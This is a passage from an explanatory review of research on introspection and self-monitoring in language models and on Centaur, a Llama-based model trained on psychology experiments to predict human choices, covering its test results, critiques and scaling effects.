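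Attention heads hardly mattered in this task. The two studies' results probably differ because Zou and colleagues injected the concept at one word and asked about it later, so the model had to carry the information forward. In the original task, the injection continued up to and during the answer.

Each of these mechanisms carries information about the network's state and changes what the model says. They are the closest examples so far of a monitor that formed without being designed. But many of the gate features also respond to ordinary text in which someone answers "no", so they don't seem to be dedicated to self-monitoring. Neither study tested whether disabling the mechanism makes a model worse at correcting its own mistakes, which would be evidence that the mechanism helps regulate the network.

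### Size and later training

Larger models generally do better, but the evidence is thin. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* used tests that a bias towards answering yes couldn't distort, and found that models with 1 billion parameters performed at or below chance, while the ability appeared at 2 to 3 billion and mostly rose with size. Ji-An and colleagues also found stronger control in larger models. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models Lindsey tested, but general capability was a poor guide to success among the others. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that most results on size come from very small models or commercial ones of undisclosed size.

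Post-training matters for this ability, since none of the models that Lindsey tested without it scored more hits than false alarms. Macar and colleagues followed one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, through its stages of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, it claimed to detect thoughts more often when there were none than when there were some. The ability appeared at the next stage, when the model was trained on pairs of answers in which one was preferred to the other. Training on any one type of data worked to some extent.

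Nobody designed this stage to produce self-monitoring, so it counts against the claim that designers must build the ability in. It also counts against the simplest argument for scale, that predicting more text is enough.

Later training can also hide the ability. Training models to refuse certain requests seems to make them deny having internal states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They also trained a single fixed pattern to add to the activations, which raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. They think the pattern mostly makes the model more likely to report what it has already registered.

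*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found a similar gap with an injected state of pain. The state changed a model's behaviour, and researchers could read it from the activations where the answer was forming, but without training the model almost never reported pain more often than in matched control conditions. The one exception was an excess of 2.2 percentage points. The model learned to name the state without error when trained to do so.

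### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

A separate network could do the reading instead. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared the two arrangements in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by training models to explain themselves and other models. The explanations covered what a feature inside the network responds to, how changing the network's internal activity would affect its output, and which input words mattered. The researchers checked the explanations against the results of standard methods for analysing networks.

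Models trained to explain themselves did better on all three kinds of explanation than other models trained to explain them. With only 0.8% of the training examples, self-explanation matched a simpler method that looks up the most similar known cases. But the models didn't always have this ability at first and had to acquire it through fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning changes the explainer's weights, so the trained explainer is a modified copy of the model it explains. Explanations also improved the more closely the explainer resembled that model. Much of the advantage may therefore come from similarity rather than from a model's special access to its own states. A higher module built as a separate monitor could then work well if it started as a copy of the network it monitors, much as Hi Robot's upper model benefited from training on its own robot's data.

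Results from other comparisons conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanation of an answer helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from different models did, even stronger ones. Those models all came from other families, so the advantage could again reflect resemblance rather than access. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two models on the same data to predict their own and each other's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour just as well as the other model did itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar result for sampling temperature, the setting that determines how random a model's choice of words is. Models guessed their own temperature no better than they guessed that of other models.

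### From monitoring to regulation

In Nelson and Narens's scheme, monitoring matters because it guides control. Most of the experiments on language models test the two separately. The models Lindsey tested reported a disturbance but didn't have to do anything about it. When they raised or lowered a representation, they were following an instruction, not responding to something they had noticed. Neurofeedback comes closer to connecting monitoring with control, but the researchers did the monitoring and sent the model the score.

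The survey by Liu and colleagues suggests that the link between reading and regulating internal states is weak in ordinary work as well. Models can often predict better than chance whether they will succeed at a task, but they seldom change their approach in response. GPT models largely failed to predict what they would later remember, which is the judgement Nelson and Narens's student relies on. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, could not keep track of how long its reasoning was. In a sign of progress, GPT-5 could describe how it weighed the factors in a decision about as well as people can, which GPT-4o could not.

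People also monitor themselves imperfectly. They often invent reasons for their behaviour and can badly misjudge their own learning. But they do act on their judgements, which language models often fail to do.

Adding a regulator can help. Liu and colleagues describe a system that detects signs of reflection in a model's reasoning and stops the reasoning once the model has done enough, which shortened it by almost 35% with little loss of accuracy. Another system separated reasoning from control and trained the two parts independently, which improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. These parts are useful, like the Monitor in the Tower of Hanoi planner, but they haven't been proved necessary, because training may also teach a single network to use what it already registers about its own states. In one line of work that the survey covers, researchers rewarded models for judging their own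 performance accurately as well as for the usual training goals, and the models became consistently better at expressing their uncertainty.

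## Centaur: one network trained to predict human choices

Marcel Binz, a cognitive scientist at Helmholtz Munich in Germany, and his colleagues wanted a model that gives the answer a person would give, mistakes included, whereas engineers built most of the systems described so far to get the right answer. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, Centaur. It is one network, with no separate module for memory, planning or self-control. If it behaves as people do in a wide range of experiments, then a system can show a human pattern of choices and errors without those modules.

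### Training and scoring

The researchers gathered data from 160 psychology experiments and wrote out each participant's session as text. The collection, Psych-101, covers 60,092 people and 10,681,650 choices. One transcript might describe two slot machines, B and C, then record that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points, then pressed B and got nothing. In other experiments, people remembered letters, chose between lotteries or picked the odd one out of three objects.

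Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They kept its weights fixed and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number, which they trained to predict the participants' choices. The training ignored errors on all other words in the transcripts.

They scored the model in the same way as a language model's loss, but counted only the choices:

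score = −ln p(participant's choice)

Suppose the model gives machine C a probability of 80% and machine B 20%. The score for that choice is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the participant presses C and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if they press B. The final score is the average over all choices and, as with loss, lower is better.

The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with the original Llama and with cognitive models that psychologists had written for particular kinds of task. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101.

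| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. Among the experiments that had a specialised model, Centaur beat it in all but one.

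The comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialised models. As Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, psychologists usually fit such a model to some of a person's choices and use it to predict the rest. Here the models had to predict the choices of people whose data had not been used to fit them. Centaur can pick up a new person's habits as it reads the session, which is harder for a formula with fixed settings.

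### New tasks

The new story had the same structure as a Psych-101 game in which spaceships look for treasure on other planets, but it used magic carpets instead of spaceships. The game with three slot machines was a larger change, since Psych-101 has games with two machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The specialised model transferred badly to this game, scoring 0.98, only a little better than the 1.10 it would have got by guessing.

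Centaur's training on human choices included no logical reasoning tasks, and its result on them is less impressive than it looks. The questions came from a law school admission test that normally offers five answers. If the experiment kept that format, giving each answer an equal chance would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. The training improved on Llama's score, but perhaps only by making wrong predictions less confident.

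Later evidence supports the claim that some of the training carries over. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger collection, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants. Centaur predicted people better than the original model did on Psych-201 tasks it had not trained on. The gain was consistent but fairly small, averaging 0.28 standard deviations.

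### Brain recordings

Binz and colleagues also tested whether training on choices had made the network's internal activity more like the brain's. They used brain scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in a version of the treasure game whose stories were not in Psych-101. They predicted the activity of each brain region from the network's internal state, much as Sourati and colleagues later did with their six experts. Centaur's states consistently predicted brain activity better than Llama's, and far better than those of a conventional cognitive model.

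The gain was much smaller for five people who read sentences in a scanner. The correlation between predicted and actual brain activity rose by 0.007, which was barely significant, and no single layer improved significantly. But the researchers ran this test mainly to check that the new training hadn't damaged Llama's existing match to brain activity.

These results suggest that Centaur's internal state contains some of the same information as the brain's. They don't show that the network divides its work as the brain does, because one long list of numbers can hold that information without any such division. Orr, Cranford and colleagues object in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that nobody has mapped Centaur onto the brain's larger systems, as researchers have done for some older cognitive architectures.

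### Predicting a player and playing the game

Before each prediction, Centaur reads everything the participant has done so far, which can make prediction easy. Someone who plays one slot machine for 50 trials and then another for 50 repeats the previous choice on 98 of the last 99 trials. A rule that always predicts a repeat gets those 98 right, but it would never switch machines if it played the game itself. Namazova and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a model should also be tested by playing alone, seeing only its own choices and their results.

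Binz and colleagues had tried this on three tasks. One was the horizon task, a game with two slot machines, in which Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored about as much as they did. In another, it had to predict other players' moves. It was right 64% of the time for human players and 35% for artificial ones, which people also find harder to predict.

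Namazova and colleagues got worse results with Centaur. In one game, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted people's choices in this game better than Llama did, but when it played on its own, it adapted to the swap less well than a standard learning formula, and in some runs it never switched. Because the comparison was with a formula and not with people, this is better evidence that Centaur adapts poorly than that it behaves unlike people.

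They also disagreed with Binz and colleagues about the horizon task. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur didn't show this effect. Binz and colleagues had instead compared total reward and an overall tendency to explore, and a model can match people on both without showing the effect that the experiment was designed to detect.

Among Centaur's failures, the most relevant to the case for higher modules was on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which neuropsychologists use to measure executive control. The player has to work out a sorting rule from feedback and find a new one when the rule changes without warning. Centaur, which had not trained on the test, kept to the old rule or lost track of the right one much more often than people do, and a specialised model did better. But nobody has compared the same network with and without a module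 for detecting rule changes, so the failure doesn't show that Centaur needs one.

### Does Centaur use the task?

Another worry is that Centaur mostly continues patterns in a participant's earlier choices. Xie and Zhu (2025) raised it in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, and Liu and Ding (2025) tested it in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, using the four tasks where Centaur fits people best. They changed the prompts in three ways: removing the instructions, removing everything except the choices, and replacing the instructions with an order always to answer J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

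But all three changes made Centaur's predictions worse, so it used at least some of what they removed. The false instruction is an odd test of understanding, because Centaur had to predict one participant, and the transcript showed that participant ignoring the order to press J. A person trying to guess the next choice would soon ignore it too. Binz and colleagues had not answered questions about the study when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

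Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader version of the test. They used 27 experiments and eight smaller models, which they had trained on Psych-101 much as Binz and colleagues trained Centaur. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived each change:

R = (ln k − score after the change) / (ln k − original score)

Here k is the number of possible answers, and ln k is the score for guessing, which is 0.69 with two answers. If a model's score worsens from 0.44 to 0.48, it keeps (0.69 − 0.48) / (0.69 − 0.44) = 0.84 of its advantage over guessing.

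The average result was the same when Oh and Gobet removed the instructions, so instructions matter fairly little, as Liu and Ding had found. Oh and Gobet then replaced what the participants saw and the feedback they received with vague phrases such as "some points", and R fell to −0.12. With little left except the choices, it was −0.26. On average, earlier choices are clearly not enough for these models to predict the next one.

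A negative R means that the models did worse than guessing. Models that only lacked information should do about as well as guessing, so the strange wording probably also disrupted their predictions. The figures may therefore exaggerate how much the models rely on the missing details. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly affected predictions in an experiment where the trials were independent, but it did affect them in one where each offer depended on the previous answer. A model that only continued sequences would be unlikely to show this difference.

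### Abilities that no person has

Most people can repeat a list of about seven digits. Centaur had predicted people's performance on this task better than a specialised model did. But when Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues gave it longer lists, it sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. Bowers (2025) also reports that it could respond accurately in one millisecond when asked to, presumably because the model treats a response time as just more text.

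The result with digits occurs because a transformer can look back at any earlier token in its text, so a long list remains available. Training on human data can teach the network how often people fail at the usual list lengths, but it doesn't give the network a small memory.

Centaur can also miss differences that are obvious to people. According to Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026), it treated cutting off an elder's beard to shame him as morally equivalent to cutting it off to shave him.

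Orr and colleagues object more generally that a theory of cognition rules out some behaviour. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could have learned that pattern just as well if the data had contained it. Centaur has trouble predicting artificial players, which partly answers the objection by showing that the trained model favours human patterns. But the objection is about what the network could have learned, and on that point Orr and colleagues are probably right.

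Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, add that even a model that passed such tests would not explain how people think. Binz partly agrees. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet offer a new theory of the mind, and that he hopes it will serve as a benchmark for new theories. Orr and colleagues note that the published paper claims less than the first draft, which presented Centaur as a unified model of cognition.

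The paper shows how Centaur can help researchers find an explanation for people's choices. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The language model DeepSeek-R1 suggested that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule did not. In all of them, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers wrote a new rule that takes a weighted average of the two considerations, and it fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. On a measure where lower is better, the new rule scored 71.7, Centaur 72.5 and the first rule 181.7.

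### Does scale make models more human-like?

Model size hardly matters for experiments like those in the training data. Oh and Gobet found that training on human choices improved their eight main models' scores by 0.19 on average, while going from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters improved them by only 0.02. With enough added weights, the 0.6-billion model matched their reproduction of Centaur. Size mattered much more on 18 experiments outside the training data, where the eight models' scores ranged from 0.79 to 1.03 and the largest model in each family did best.

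In their 2026 study, Binz and colleagues found that among general language models with only pretraining, newer ones matched human choices more closely than older ones. Post-training made the match worse in almost every comparison, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small but growing. For Alibaba's Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the gap rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

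A likely reason is that post-training rewards correct and helpful answers, and people's answers are often neither. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) had reported that training on human feedback makes models more human-like, but it used far fewer experiments. More pretraining can therefore make a model more human-like while more post-training makes it less so, even though companies use both to make models more capable.

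People linger on words they don't expect, so researchers compare reading times with surprisal, which is a language model's loss on a single word. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler tested thirteen models from two families in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (2023). Within each family, the better a model was at predicting text, the worse its surprisal matched reading times. Surprisal from larger models underpredicted how long people spend on names, probably because those models had memorised more of them.

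Nautilus reported in July 2026 that more accurate models still fit reading times less well, and gave memory as the reason. Some sentences are hard for people because they have to remember the beginning until they reach the end, while a model can look back. This doesn't contradict the progress on Psych-201, because choices in experiments often depend on knowledge and preferences that a model can learn from more text, while reading speed depends partly on limits that the model doesn't have.

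Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf compared more than 600 image-recognition models in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024). As the models grew, their behaviour kept becoming more like people's, but their match with recordings from the visual areas of primate brains levelled off. So a network can evidently come to behave more like a person without its internal activity becoming more like a brain's.

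Some vision scientists are more pessimistic, and Nautilus quotes a recent paper that calls for new methods tailored to biological vision. Others are trying scale again, this time with brain data. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University and others have released or begun building models trained on large amounts of it. Training on brain data might raise the limit that Gokce and Schrimpf found, but neuroscientists disagree about whether such models would explain how the brain works.

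**Response times.** Centaur makes each choice in a feedforward pass, so it cannot take longer over a hard one. Binz and colleagues instead used its uncertainty to predict people's response times, because people tend to respond more slowly when several answers seem equally good. A formula based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in nearly four million response times, compared with 77% for the specialised models and 75% for Llama. These percentages probably include stable differences between people or experiments, which this kind of formula fits separately, so Centaur's uncertainty probably explains less than 87%.

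Andrea de Varda, one of the MIT researchers who looked for specialised neurons, and colleagues compared reasoning models with people on seven kinds of reasoning task in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). The problems and types of task that led models to write longer chains of thought also took people longer. However, the 2026 finding that reasoning models predict human responses less well than base models suggests that reasoning models may need longer on the same problems as people do and still give less human answers.

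### What a good fit can reveal about architecture

Two different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In a Science news story that Kritik Bakış reprinted as *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which show the same time but work differently inside. Similarly, in the experiment with product ratings, a network with 70 billion parameters and a weighted average of two simple considerations fitted people's choices equally well, so the fit alone can't show which is closer to how people choose.

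Centaur shows that a single network can predict many human choices without a higher module. But predicting a person's choice from their earlier ones is easier than behaving like that person, and Centaur's results were mixed in tests where it played alone. The match between chains of thought and response times has a similar limit. It suggests that both people and reasoning models do more work in sequence on harder problems, but a loop can do that without anything supervising it.

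Failures are often more informative than average scores, both when they remain after training on human data and when they appear without it, as did the slips of Botvinick and Plaut's coffee-making network. Centaur's memory for digits shows that it stores information differently from people, regardless of its average score.

A direct test would be to train networks with different architectures on the same human choices. Binz and colleagues suggest doing this with Psych-101 and expect the best design to contain both specialised and general-purpose modules. Oh and Gobet don't test that prediction, because all fourteen of their models are ordinary transformers.
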